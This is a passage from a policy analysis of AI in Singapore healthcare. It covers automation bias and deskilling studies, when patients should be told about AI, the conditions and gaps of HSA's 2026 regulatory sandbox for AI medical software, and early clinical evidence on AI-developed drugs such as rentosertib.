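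The *Civil Law Act 1909* allows anyone liable for damage to recover a contribution from others liable for the same damage, in whatever proportion a court finds just. For example, a hospital that pays S$500,000 could recover S$300,000 from a developer whom the court holds 60% responsible. But the hospital must first show that the developer would itself have been liable to the patient, which may be difficult when the developer holds the test data.

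### Whether a reviewing clinician catches errors

In August 2026 the MP Yip Hon Weng asked Ong whether MOH would announce specific safeguards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Teo reports that Ong named none, but warned against hype and said that hospitals should deploy AI in line with clinical protocols and let clinicians make the final judgement. Leaving the final judgement to clinicians does not guard against automation bias, because the bias affects that judgement.

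Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested how wrong AI recommendations affect doctors' diagnoses in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, to two groups. Each doctor worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received sound recommendations for all six cases, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores in the three sound cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each of the three flawed ones.

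The training evidently did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. However, the trial compared bad AI advice with good AI advice and had no group without AI, so part of the difference reflects the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved the participants' decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without any.

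Experience helps clinicians resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
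| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital that assumes its doctors will correct 90% of an AI tool's mistakes should therefore test that assumption before relying on it. However, these percentages come from a simulation with a 30% error rate, and no hospital would knowingly keep a tool with that error rate. If errors were rarer, they would affect fewer patients, but doctors would also have fewer reminders to stay alert.

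The best evidence on the other side comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial using 107 patients' cases. General cardiologists assessed the cases with or without AMIE, a medical language model from Google, and specialists then judged the assessments. They found clinically significant errors in 24.3% of the unaided assessments and 13.1% of the aided ones. The general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented details, in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They usually spotted the hallucinations, many of which were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex.

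The two trials are compatible because a tool can mislead doctors whenever it is wrong and still leave patients better off on average. Qazi and colleagues planted errors to see what would happen when the AI was wrong, whereas the cardiology trial measured the overall effect of a model that was usually right. The cardiologists also had detailed test results to compare with the model's output, which a busy doctor may not have time to study.

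In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the improvement, and having the model reason longer did not fix this. The doctors who stand to gain most from AI are therefore often the least able to notice its errors.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explaining an AI's recommendations does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong ones. Under HSA's classification rules, some decision-support software can qualify for the lowest risk class partly because professionals can review the basis for its advice, but they may still miss flaws when they do.

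As AI improves, human review can start to do harm. In a hypothetical example, a tool is wrong in 200 of 10,000 cases. Doctors correct 40% of those errors, or 80, but wrongly override 1% of the 9,800 correct answers, which adds 98 new errors. The tool would have done slightly better alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier trial with a similar pattern, in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

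A hospital should therefore count both the errors that its reviewers correct and the ones they introduce. A simple method is to insert a few known errors into a training session or old cases and see how many the staff find. Reviewers' mistakes don't justify removing the doctor, who can examine the patient and notice that the AI has the wrong record.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians have a duty to maintain their skills because of a concern that relying on AI may erode them. A much-discussed Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), supports this concern. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software points out possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. After its introduction, the doctors used it for some colonoscopies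 and not others.

The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference is six patients in every hundred, with a plausible range of about two to ten. A real decline of this size would be serious, because a missed adenoma can become cancer years later.

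It is less certain that AI caused the decline. The study did not randomly assign doctors to centres with or without AI, so other changes could have contributed. The four centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, and busier doctors may find less. Most tellingly, the detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so this lower rate suggests that the patients or the workload had changed too.

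The result is still a good reason to keep measuring. A Singapore hospital could record each doctor's detection rate before introducing such software, then schedule regular sessions without it. If the software helps, patients in those sessions would get slightly worse care, so the hospital should hold no more sessions than it needs. Doctors can also practise on old X-rays and other stored images without risk to patients.

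### When patients should be told

MOH and HSA recommend telling patients about AI when it matters to an informed decision about their care, but they do not expect hospitals to disclose every AI tool they use. For example, a patient deciding on surgery would normally want to know if the case for it is based largely on an AI risk score, but would gain little from hearing that AI had set her scan's place in the radiologist's queue.

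The High Court took a similar approach to ordinary medicine in a 2025 childbirth case described by Kennedys. It held that requiring doctors to get explicit consent for each act within a procedure would be impractical and an unreasonable burden. A hospital could reasonably treat much of its AI the same way, and NUS Medicine (2023) questioned the common intuition that patients must always know when AI has contributed to a decision. But how courts will interpret section 37 is still uncertain.

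The interpretation of "matters" can affect whether patients are told about an AI tool. For example, an AI model in use at Singapore hospitals predicts the risk of diabetic kidney disease up to three years ahead. Associate Professor Bee said in an article published by Synapxe that patients had not been told about the AI, but that the hospital would encourage doctors to explain it if it came to affect treatment significantly. But a prediction is useful mainly because it changes what doctors do. If a high score leads a doctor to recommend another drug, the patient has to decide whether to take it, and the score is part of the reason for the recommendation.

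Section 37 also protects patients with unusual concerns. In one of the Bill's illustrations, a patient worried about paralysis asks about a flu vaccine. Her doctor must discuss a very rare side effect that he could leave out for most people. Similarly, if a patient says that she distrusts AI and asks whether it influenced the advice to have a biopsy, the answer is probably material to her decision. A concern that appears only in her medical records can also make information material. To answer her, the doctor needs to know which tools the hospital used, including any that ran in the background.

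Some reasons to tell patients about AI have nothing to do with choosing a treatment. Ng wrote that he had not started using an AI scribe because he was still wondering how to tell patients that their voices "will be recorded and stored". A scribe seldom affects the choice between two drugs, so a test based on treatment decisions would not normally require doctors to mention it. But many people would want to know they are being recorded before they discuss their drinking or their marriage. A short spoken notice at the start would be enough.

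Patients who are told about AI may still have no right to refuse it. Wong argues that they should be able to withdraw consent to treatment with any AI medical device, which is more than the guidelines recommend. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* advises doctors to obtain informed consent for AI in some situations. A refusal is easy to honour for an AI scribe, because the doctor can type the notes instead. It is harder when software sorts every scan in a hospital, because a patient who opts out might wait longer. Consent therefore makes most sense where the hospital can offer a real alternative.

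### Who decides what matters

The guidelines let the organisation using the AI decide whether its use matters to patients. This is open to objection because a hospital that has paid for a tool may prefer not to invite questions about it, and a patient who never learns of the tool can't challenge the decision not to tell her. Section 37 limits this discretion, since a court can decide that a reasonable patient would have needed the information. But a court usually considers this only after someone has been hurt, and the person at risk of liability is the professional who gave the advice, even if the hospital set the policy.

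Defenders of the approach can reply that blanket notices tell patients little. A sign at the entrance reading "We use AI in your care" would satisfy a disclosure rule without telling a patient whether AI had influenced her diagnosis. Fear of liability can also distort consent. After several high-profile disciplinary cases in Singapore, including Lim's, some doctors told an official workgroup that they were practising defensively. A strict duty to disclose all AI use would probably produce longer consent forms that fewer people read.

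The reply is convincing against blanket notices, but it does not address the objection about who decides. Hospitals could publish a list of their Clinical tools, with a sentence on what each does and whether doctors normally tell patients about it. Most patients would never read the list, but journalists, patient groups and worried relatives could read it and question the hospital's choices. Publishing it would take little extra work, because a hospital that follows the guidelines already keeps a registry. A few uses call for more than a list, and the first regulatory sandbox comes with a stricter duty to inform patients.

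The government has not committed to mandatory disclosure. In September 2026 an MP asked whether it was considering this for sensitive uses of AI, including healthcare. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) replied that it would consider how organisations deploy the technology, what harms may arise and how well existing measures work. In a July reply, the ministry had cited AIHGle 2.0 as an example of guidelines that "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators feedback for future policies.

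That feedback has so far come mainly from doctors. Singapore's patient associations do not appear to have published responses to AIHGle 2.0. Goh, Tan and colleagues (2025) included patient advocates in an expert panel for *Regulating, implementing and evaluating AI in Singapore healthcare*, but that was before the revision. MOH could ask patients directly, for instance by describing ten common tools to a few hundred people in polyclinics and asking which ones would affect their decisions. This would give hospitals some evidence of what matters to patients.

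## How the first regulatory sandbox works

HSA opened the first sandbox on 13 February 2026 so that public healthcare bodies could share lower-risk AI medical software with one another. A Singapore hospital could already build AI medical software and use it on its own patients without a manufacturer's licence or HSA registration, but it could not share the software on those terms with a hospital that held a different licence.

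### The earlier in-house exception

Two provisions of the Health Sciences Authority's *Health Products (Medical Devices) Regulations 2010* create the in-house exception. It is open to 13 kinds of licensed provider, public or private, including acute hospitals, outpatient clinics and radiology services. Under the Regulations as amended up to December 2023, the provider must make the device on its own approved premises, at the request of one of its doctors or dentists, to that person's specifications, and for the use of "a particular patient".

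These conditions suit a custom-made splint better than software for thousands of patients. Even so, in its *Public Consultation on the Proposed Exemption from Manufacturer's Licensing* (2025), the Health Sciences Authority (HSA) interprets the exception as covering AI software that a provider develops for its own patients. A hospital that uses the exception for AI therefore depends on HSA's generous reading as well as on the text.

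Even on that reading, the exception does not help Synapxe or the MOH Office for Healthcare Transformation (MOHT), which build tools for many hospitals, or a cluster whose hospitals hold separate licences. Before the sandbox, they could go through licensing and registration, or each hospital could build its own version. HSA wanted to avoid paying for the same development several times. It would also have learned little from the separate versions, because the in-house exception does not require a hospital to tell HSA what it has built.

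### The conditions in the exemption order

The sandbox operates under the Health Sciences Authority's *Health Products (AI Standalone Mobile Application — Exemption) Order 2026* (S 66/2026). The order lifts the Health Products Act's requirement for a manufacturer's licence and its ban on supplying unregistered products. The rest of device law still applies.

The exemption is open to the headquarters of the three public healthcare clusters, their licensed institutions, Synapxe, and MOHT. The Health Promotion Board, the government agency that runs preventive health programmes, can receive and use the tools but is not listed as a developer. Whoever uses a tool on patients must hold a licence for the healthcare service they are providing.

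The software must be in Class A or Class B. Developers of Class B tools avoid both registration and the manufacturer's licence. Class A devices were already exempt from registration, so their developers mainly avoid the licence. HSA describes the sandbox as limited to tools that diagnose or drive care for non-critical conditions. However, the order refers only to the risk class, and HSA's classification guide also puts software that only sets out options for a critically ill patient in Class B. A tool for intensive care could therefore enter the sandbox if its output only informs care.

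A clinician of consultant rank or above who is employed in a public healthcare institution must supervise the tool's development. Consultants are senior specialists, so they can judge whether the output makes medical sense. They may know much less about machine learning. A dermatologist, for example, could easily miss that photographs of the same patient were in both the training and test data. The order does not require the consultant to have technical training or to work with someone who has it.

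The developer must notify HSA before or during manufacture of the tool, and the supplier must notify HSA before each institution starts to use it. Neither notice is a request for approval, and the order sets no waiting period, so a hospital could begin using a tool on the day HSA receives the supplier's notice.

Finally, either the chairman of the medical board or the chief executive of the institution that will use the tool must endorse it. HSA intends this to make senior leaders aware of the tools and accountable for them. But because a chief executive with no medical training can endorse a tool alone, the consultant is the only doctor the order requires to be involved.

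### Whether the software has to run on a phone

The order applies to an "AI standalone mobile application". It takes the meaning of "standalone mobile application" from the 2010 Regulations, which define it as software designed for use only with a mobile computing device. Read literally, this definition would cover an app on a doctor's tablet but exclude a program that analyses X-rays on a hospital server.

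HSA almost certainly did not intend this. Its 2022 classification guide equated "standalone medical mobile applications" with what other regulators call "software as a medical device", and HSA switched to the international term in July 2025. HSA's public documents on the sandbox also refer to AI software in general. The old term probably remained in the order because it was still in the Regulations.

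A tool outside the definition gets no exemption, and supplying it unregistered is a crime. HSA is unlikely to prosecute a hospital for relying on HSA's own description of the sandbox, but it could remove the doubt by amending the definition. The order also does not define "artificial intelligence", so it is unclear whether a simple scoring formula fitted to patient data would qualify.

### Safeguards that are not in the order

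The Health Sciences Authority (HSA) published its *Response to Feedback from Public Consultation on the Proposed Exemption* (2026) on the day the order took effect. The response describes several safeguards as requirements, but some of them are not in the order. The table compares the two documents with HSA's original proposal.

| Safeguard | Proposal, May 2025 | Order, February 2026 | HSA's response, February 2026 |
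| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class A or B only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervision by a consultant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to HSA before or during manufacture | No | Yes | No |
| Notice to HSA of deployment | At deployment | Before deployment | Before deployment |
| Endorsement by a senior leader | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly self-attestation to ISO 13485 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Check against an internal product control checklist | Yes | No | No |
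| Telling patients | No | No | Yes |
| Discussing registration on wider deployment | No | No | Yes |

Self-attestation means that the developer confirms each year that its quality system meets ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers. HSA compares this to its approach for Class A software. The rules are stricter for companies that make Class B devices, which need an independent certificate and must show HSA their latest audit report when they apply for a licence. An outside auditor may find a fault that the developer has overlooked or would rather not report.

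Deployers must tell patients whenever a tool developed under the sandbox will be used in their care. This duty is broader than the advice in AIHGle 2.0, which recommends disclosure only when AI matters to an informed decision. HSA has not specified whether a doctor must mention the tool or whether a notice in the waiting room is enough.

The order gives HSA no clear way to enforce these two safeguards. A hospital that meets all the order's conditions keeps the exemption even if it tells no patients, so HSA could not treat its unregistered tool as illegal for that reason. The Regulations do not help HSA enforce ISO 13485 either, because they impose the standard on licensed manufacturers and the sandbox is for unlicensed ones.

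HSA could also apply pressure by asking for the self-attestation in its notification form, and MOH could do so by making disclosure a condition of a hospital's healthcare licence. A licence condition would not apply to a developer such as Synapxe if it holds no healthcare licence, but MOH oversees Synapxe anyway. Neither the consultation paper nor the response identifies which method HSA will use. Adding both safeguards to the order would be simpler and would show patients and hospitals that the safeguards are binding.

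Sandbox developers must still prove that their tools are safe, because the Regulations require every manufacturer, licensed or not, to keep objective evidence that a device meets HSA's safety and performance requirements. Under the sandbox, HSA does not review that evidence before the tool reaches patients, so a weak study might be discovered only after an incident or an inspection.

### Penalties

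In the 2025 consultation paper, the Health Sciences Authority warned that anyone who broke the exemption's conditions would commit an offence under the Health Products Act. The maximum penalty is a fine of S$50,000, two years in prison, or both. For breaches of duties that apply after a device is in use, such as reporting adverse effects, the paper gives a maximum penalty of a S$20,000 fine, 12 months in prison, or both.

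The Health Sciences Authority's 2026 response repeats only the lower penalty. The higher penalty still applies, because a developer that fails to meet the conditions loses its exemption and is then manufacturing without a licence or supplying an unregistered device. The maximum fine for unlicensed manufacture may also double to S$100,000 for a corporation, as Global Compliance News (2022) noted after a company was charged with making surgical masks without a licence.

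A fine is a weak deterrent for a state-owned hospital, since it mostly moves public money back to the government. The hospital's leaders probably worry more about the publicity or having personally endorsed a tool that harmed someone.

### A skin app from Synapxe

Suppose Synapxe builds a Class B app for doctors' tablets that analyses photographs of moles to help tell malignant ones from benign ones. It would take these steps:

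1. It writes the app's intended purpose and confirms that the app belongs in Class B.
2. It finds a consultant dermatologist employed at a public hospital to supervise the design, testing and output.
3. It notifies HSA before it finishes building the app.
4. It asks the chairman of the medical board or the chief executive of the first hospital to endorse the app.
5. It notifies HSA that the hospital is about to deploy the app, and the hospital can then start using it.

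HSA writes in its response that the hospital or cluster must send the notice before deployment. But under the order, the supplier, here Synapxe, must send it. If Synapxe relied on the response and left the notice to the hospital, it could lose its exemption.

The exemption may also have a gap. The Health Products Act, as published by Singapore Statutes Online, separately requires a licence for wholesale supply, which includes giving a product to someone who will supply it again. Using a device on a patient counts as supply, so on a plain reading, Synapxe is a wholesaler when it gives the app to a hospital. The Regulations let a licensed manufacturer sell its own devices wholesale without another licence, but Synapxe would not be a licensed manufacturer. Unless another exception applies, Synapxe may need a wholesaler's licence to share the app through the sandbox, which HSA designed for sharing.

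After the launch, Synapxe would self-attest each year, the hospital would inform patients, and the usual duty to report adverse effects would apply. Each additional hospital would need its own endorsement, and Synapxe would have to send HSA another notice, but nobody would have to repeat the development. The order never requires HSA to examine the test results.

As more hospitals use the app, more patients are likely to be wrongly reassured. If this happens to one patient in 2,000, a hospital that uses the app on 2,000 patients a year can expect one case a year, and ten hospitals of that size can expect ten in total. HSA plans to "engage" developers on registration once a tool spreads across public healthcare. It has not said how many hospitals or patients would trigger this, and the order does not require developers to register. Without a threshold, Synapxe cannot plan for the cost of registration,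 and HSA may raise the subject only after most public hospitals depend on the app.

### Where the exemption stops

Changing one fact at a time shows the limits of the exemption.

| Change to the example | Why the exemption fails | What the developer would normally need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A private start-up builds the app jointly with Synapxe | Every joint manufacturer must be one of the listed public bodies | A manufacturer's licence and registration |
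| Synapxe describes the app as diagnosing melanoma, which makes it Class C | Only Class A and B tools qualify | A manufacturer's licence and registration |
| Synapxe supplies the app to a private hospital | Only licensed public healthcare bodies and the Health Promotion Board may use it | A manufacturer's licence and registration |

The start-up's exclusion raises the difficult question of who counts as a manufacturer. Under the Health Products Act, manufacture includes any process carried out in the course of making a product. A contractor that trains the model on hospital photographs would probably be a joint manufacturer, but a cloud provider that rents out computers probably would not.

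The order does not make clear whether a company that supplies a general-purpose AI model counts as a joint manufacturer. If Synapxe adapted a commercial image model, most of the app's abilities might come from the company that built the model. But that company made the model for general use and took no part in turning it into a medical device, so it probably isn't a joint manufacturer. HSA should clarify this, because few public hospitals will want to build a modern image or language model from scratch.

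The exclusion also covers public bodies that are not on the list. Universities and the government's Agency for Science, Technology and Research cannot jointly manufacture a sandbox tool, even though Ong called them key partners in biomedical innovation in his March speech. The consortium behind SIMFONI, the national medical foundation model, is not on the list either. It could give its work to Synapxe or a hospital to adapt, but if it helped build the final device, the device would appear to lose the exemption.

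In the Class C example, only the claimed role of the output has changed, which gives developers a reason to claim a smaller role for their tools. A smaller claim will not make the app safer if doctors treat its answer as a diagnosis, so hospitals need to check how staff use it.

A private hospital can't receive Synapxe's app through the sandbox, but it can still build its own for its own patients under the in-house exception, which has no limit on risk class. On HSA's reading, a private hospital could therefore use its own Class C tool without notifying HSA, while two public hospitals sharing a Class B tool must send notices and obtain endorsements. Stricter rules for sharing make some sense, since an error in a shared tool affects more people and the hospital using it may not know the developers. But a single large hospital can also expose many patients to a dangerous tool, so HSA should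 at least ask hospitals to notify it of Class C tools they build in-house.

The restriction to public providers also affects tools meant for primary care. Synapxe's ACE-AI risk model, for example, is meant for private clinics as well as polyclinics. If it is an unregistered medical device, the sandbox might cover its use in polyclinics but not its supply to private clinics.

### The consultation and the private sector

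HSA consulted the public from 19 May to 19 June 2025. It described the responses as "generally positive" but did not publish them or report how many it received, so readers cannot tell how common any particular view was among respondents.

Some respondents wanted stricter controls, including further international technical standards, cybersecurity requirements and eventual registration. HSA replied that public healthcare bodies must already follow cybersecurity and data security rules. It kept self-attestation, added the duty to tell patients, and promised to discuss registration with developers whose tools come into wider use. This partly addresses the respondents' concerns, although the order includes none of the three measures they requested.

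Others wanted to widen the sandbox by letting healthcare professionals other than doctors supervise development, and by admitting private hospitals and software companies. HSA kept the requirement for a consultant, saying it ensures that a qualified medical practitioner supervises the work. This requirement is probably too narrow for some tools. A senior pharmacist may be the best person to supervise software that sorts patients by how much pharmaceutical care they need, and a consultant could still review the result.

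HSA has a reasonable case for starting with the public sector. MOH oversees every eligible developer, the hospitals follow similar security rules, and HSA can ask a small number of institutions for information. If a tool goes wrong, it should be fairly easy to find out who is using it and have them stop.

The case for private access is that a tool's risk depends on what it does and how well its developer has tested it. Private hospitals are licensed under the same Healthcare Services Act and employ experienced specialists. The present rule also puts companies at a disadvantage. A company selling public hospitals a skin app equivalent to Synapxe's must pay for certification and registration, while Synapxe needs neither. Public hospitals may then choose the app that reached them sooner over one that passed an independent review.

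The exclusion fits poorly with Ong's speech on 10 March, less than a month after the order took effect. Ong called the sandbox "practical and useful", then invited private partners to work with public health institutions to improve and transform healthcare. He did not mention that a tool could not enter the sandbox if a private partner had helped to make it.

A company can still develop a device with a hospital and register it in the normal way. The Regulations also let anyone manufacture a device for clinical research without a manufacturer's licence, so a company and a hospital could test an early version in a study. These routes suit a company that plans to sell the product widely, but they are less attractive to a small firm whose only customer would be a group of public hospitals. The sandbox might have encouraged that kind of partnership.

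Ong's justification does not explain why private developers are excluded. He argued that developers need good real-life data from hospitals to build AI tools, which are therefore "inherently not laboratory products". But a company working inside a hospital under a data agreement can use the same data. HSA could admit private co-developers if a public hospital remained responsible for the tool and the company obtained ISO 13485 certification from an outside body. That would test whether the arrangement works for private developers without opening the sandbox to every company.

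### The 12-month assessment and later sandboxes

In the consultation paper, HSA planned to monitor the exemption for 12 months, or longer if it had too few tools or indicators to judge by. If the 12 months began when the order took effect, they end in mid-February 2027. The order has no expiry date, so hospitals can continue to use their tools after that unless HSA changes or revokes the order. In its 2026 response, HSA did not repeat the 12-month figure, but promised to evaluate the outcomes before deciding whether to adjust the controls or widen the scope.

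Twelve months is short for some medical tools. If the skin app entered in August 2026, HSA would have about six months of data by February, and a patient whose melanoma the app missed in December might not return to a doctor until after the assessment. Few reported adverse effects would therefore be weak evidence that the app is safe. It would be more useful to compare the app's answers with later biopsy results, including results from a sample of patients it had classed as low-risk.

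HSA has not published the indicators it will use. To judge the exemption itself, it should also measure how much time developers saved by not having to register their tools, and have its reviewers examine a few of the tools as if for registration. If the reviewers found serious faults that the consultants had missed, HSA would have good reason to restore some form of review before deployment.

By early December 2026, HSA appeared to have published no list of the tools in the sandbox, no count of the notices it had received and no results. Its industry briefing in May did not cover the sandbox, and its digital health page did not list it among the ways the agency supports innovation. Hospitals could still be using tools in the sandbox that only HSA and their patients have been told about.

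Patients and researchers can look up registered devices in HSA's public register, but sandbox tools are unregistered and will not appear there. HSA could publish each tool's name, purpose, developer and hospitals from the notices it already receives. This would take little work and would let outsiders see how many tools have entered the sandbox.

No second AI sandbox appears to have opened by then either, although Ong had spoken in March of sandboxes in the plural. Yap's *Public can approach Health Sciences Authority with various health concerns* (2026) reported that Parliament approved a consolidation of health regulation under HSA on 9 September. During the debate, the MP Choo Pei Ling noted that the Bill did not by itself create new rules for technologies such as AI-enabled medical devices, according to CNA's *Choo Pei Ling on Health Sciences Authority (Amendment) and Other Matters Bill*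 (2026). In October, Ong announced a priority track for assessing selected innovative health products, according to CNA's *Singapore moves to accelerate healthcare innovations* (2026). A sandbox tool, by contrast, can reach patients without HSA assessing it.

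## What AI-developed drugs are and whether simulation can replace early trials

A new drug takes far longer to reach patients than software in the sandbox does. Research and development can cost US$2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

Drug development usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that seems to drive a disease. Chemists then look for a compound that acts on the target and improve it until they have a candidate worth developing. Tests in cells and animals show whether the candidate is toxic and suggest a safe starting dose for people. If a regulator agrees, the company tests the drug in people in three phases. The trial sizes and durations in the table are the FDA's, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

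| Stage | Main question | Size and length | What AI can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target discovery | Which molecule drives the disease? | Varies | Rank possible targets |
| Molecule design | Which compound acts on the target? | Often years | Generate compounds and predict their properties |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Does it work, and when is it toxic? | Often a year or more | Predict toxicity and choose what to test |
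| Phase 1 | Is it safe in people, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 people, several months | Suggest doses |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | Up to several hundred patients, several months to 2 years | Help choose patients and predict results |
| Phase 3 | Does it work better than the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | 300 to 3,000 patients, 1 to 4 years | Help choose hospitals and find patients |

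AI can produce the results of the first two stages, such as a ranked list of targets or a new compound. The three trial phases measure what happens to people who take the drug, and there AI mostly helps plan the trial.

### How rentosertib came from software

The most complete example is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Patients typically live only a few years after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed the drug, describes using its PandaOmics software to combine biological data from scarred tissue with published research and patents. The enzyme TNIK came first in one of the resulting rankings. Drug developers had paid it little attention as a target for this disease.

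Insilico then used a second program to generate molecules that would block TNIK. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the program worked from the structure of the enzyme's hinge region. It generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds with the hinge and added a water-repelling part to fill a deep pocket in the enzyme.

Insilico's scientists still had to make the molecules and test them in cells and animals. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing the candidate. Insilico Medicine says its 22 candidates from 2021 to 2024 took an average of 12 to 18 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional discovery. It made and tested only about 60 to 200 molecules for each candidate.

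Insilico made this comparison itself, and it covers only the work before the first trial in people. By July 2026 the company had chosen 31 drug candidates, of which 13 had clearance for human trials and one had reached phase 3. Many of the others are recent, so the low count in phase 3 is weak evidence of their quality. But it does show that much of the work comes after the stage Insilico has shortened.

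Designing molecules is also becoming possible without specialist software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) showed that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

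That is a useful rate, because a laboratory can test many designs and keep the few that work. But a protein that binds its target in a test tube may still fail as a drug. It may also bind to other proteins, or break down before it reaches the diseased tissue. The immune system may attack it. If the target doesn't drive the disease, even perfect binding won't help the patient.

### Which drugs count as AI-developed

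No regulator or scientific body has set an agreed threshold for calling a drug AI-developed. Four drugs show how much AI's role can vary.

| Drug | Disease | Target | Role of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | New for this disease, found with AI | Generated the molecule |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Already known | Machine learning and physics-based simulation helped assess more than 13,000 compounds |
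| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Already known | Its developer says it "optimized" the antibody using AI |
| Baricitinib | COVID-19 | Already known | Helped find a new use for an existing arthritis drug |

Rentosertib counts on almost any definition, while few people would call baricitinib AI-developed, since chemists had created it years before.

The dispute is mainly about zasocitinib, because it may soon become the first drug with an AI label to win approval. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and Takeda, a Japanese drug company, is developing it. The argument for the label is that machine learning helped Nimbus choose the compound. The argument against it is that the target was already known and much of the work was physics-based simulation, which calculates how strongly a molecule should bind. Chemists used such simulation long before the current wave of AI. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Nimbus's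 head of research, Peter Tummino, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. His objection carries some weight because companies usually benefit when their products are called AI-developed.

The definition also affects which company can claim the first phase 3 trial of an AI-developed drug. Insilico Medicine (2026) called its rentosertib trial the world's first phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug when it dosed the first patient in September. Generate Biomedicines had reportedly dosed the first patient in its phase 3 trial of GB-0895 in January. Insilico's claim holds only if GB-0895, an antibody optimised with AI, doesn't count as "generative AI-driven".

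Ong's statement in March that HSA had received no application for an AI-developed drug has the same weakness. Large drug companies commonly use machine learning somewhere in their research, so HSA may already have approved drugs that AI helped to develop in a small way. A technology-neutral regulator should require the same standard of proof either way, but any count of how often AI-developed drugs succeed depends heavily on whether it includes such drugs.

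### Rentosertib in patients

Rentosertib went through phase 1 in the usual way. Seventy-eight healthy people took part in a randomised, placebo-controlled trial, and a separate phase 1 trial in China gave comparable results on safety and how the body handles the drug.

The phase 2a trial, published in June 2025, enrolled 71 patients at 22 hospitals in China. The researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three regimens (30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day) for 12 weeks. They primarily tested safety, but also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which falls as the lungs scar.

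Patients on 60 mg gained an average of 98.4 mL, while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL. This is encouraging, because existing drugs only slow the decline. But each group had only 17 or 18 patients. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) gives a plausible range of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the gain on 60 mg, and a range from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL for placebo. On a rough calculation from these ranges, the true difference between the groups could be from about zero to about 240 mL.

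The side effects deserve more attention than they got in the announcements. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver injury or dysfunction. Four of them were also taking nintedanib, a standard drug for the disease. Only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the highest dose completed the course, compared with 88% on placebo. These dropouts make the lung results less certain, because the researchers had to estimate some of the missing measurements.

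PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), from the Peking hospital that led the trial, lists diarrhoea and abnormal liver function as the most common side effects, each in 14.8% of patients, which matches eight of the 54 who received rentosertib. The hospital says all side effects resolved once patients stopped the drug and that there were "no serious safety issues". That seems generous, because patients would have to take rentosertib for years, many of them alongside nintedanib, and a third of those on the most promising dose did not finish three months.

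The phase 3 trial should settle much of this. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) describes a plan to give 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity. A year is long enough to see whether the early gain lasts and whether liver problems become more common. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

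All the phase 2a patients lived in China and were of similar race, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation. This is a smaller problem for Singapore than for Europe because most people in Singapore are of Chinese descent, but the trial provides little evidence on Malay and Indian patients. A separate phase 2a trial planned for the United States would add 60 patients.

### Zasocitinib and the first filings

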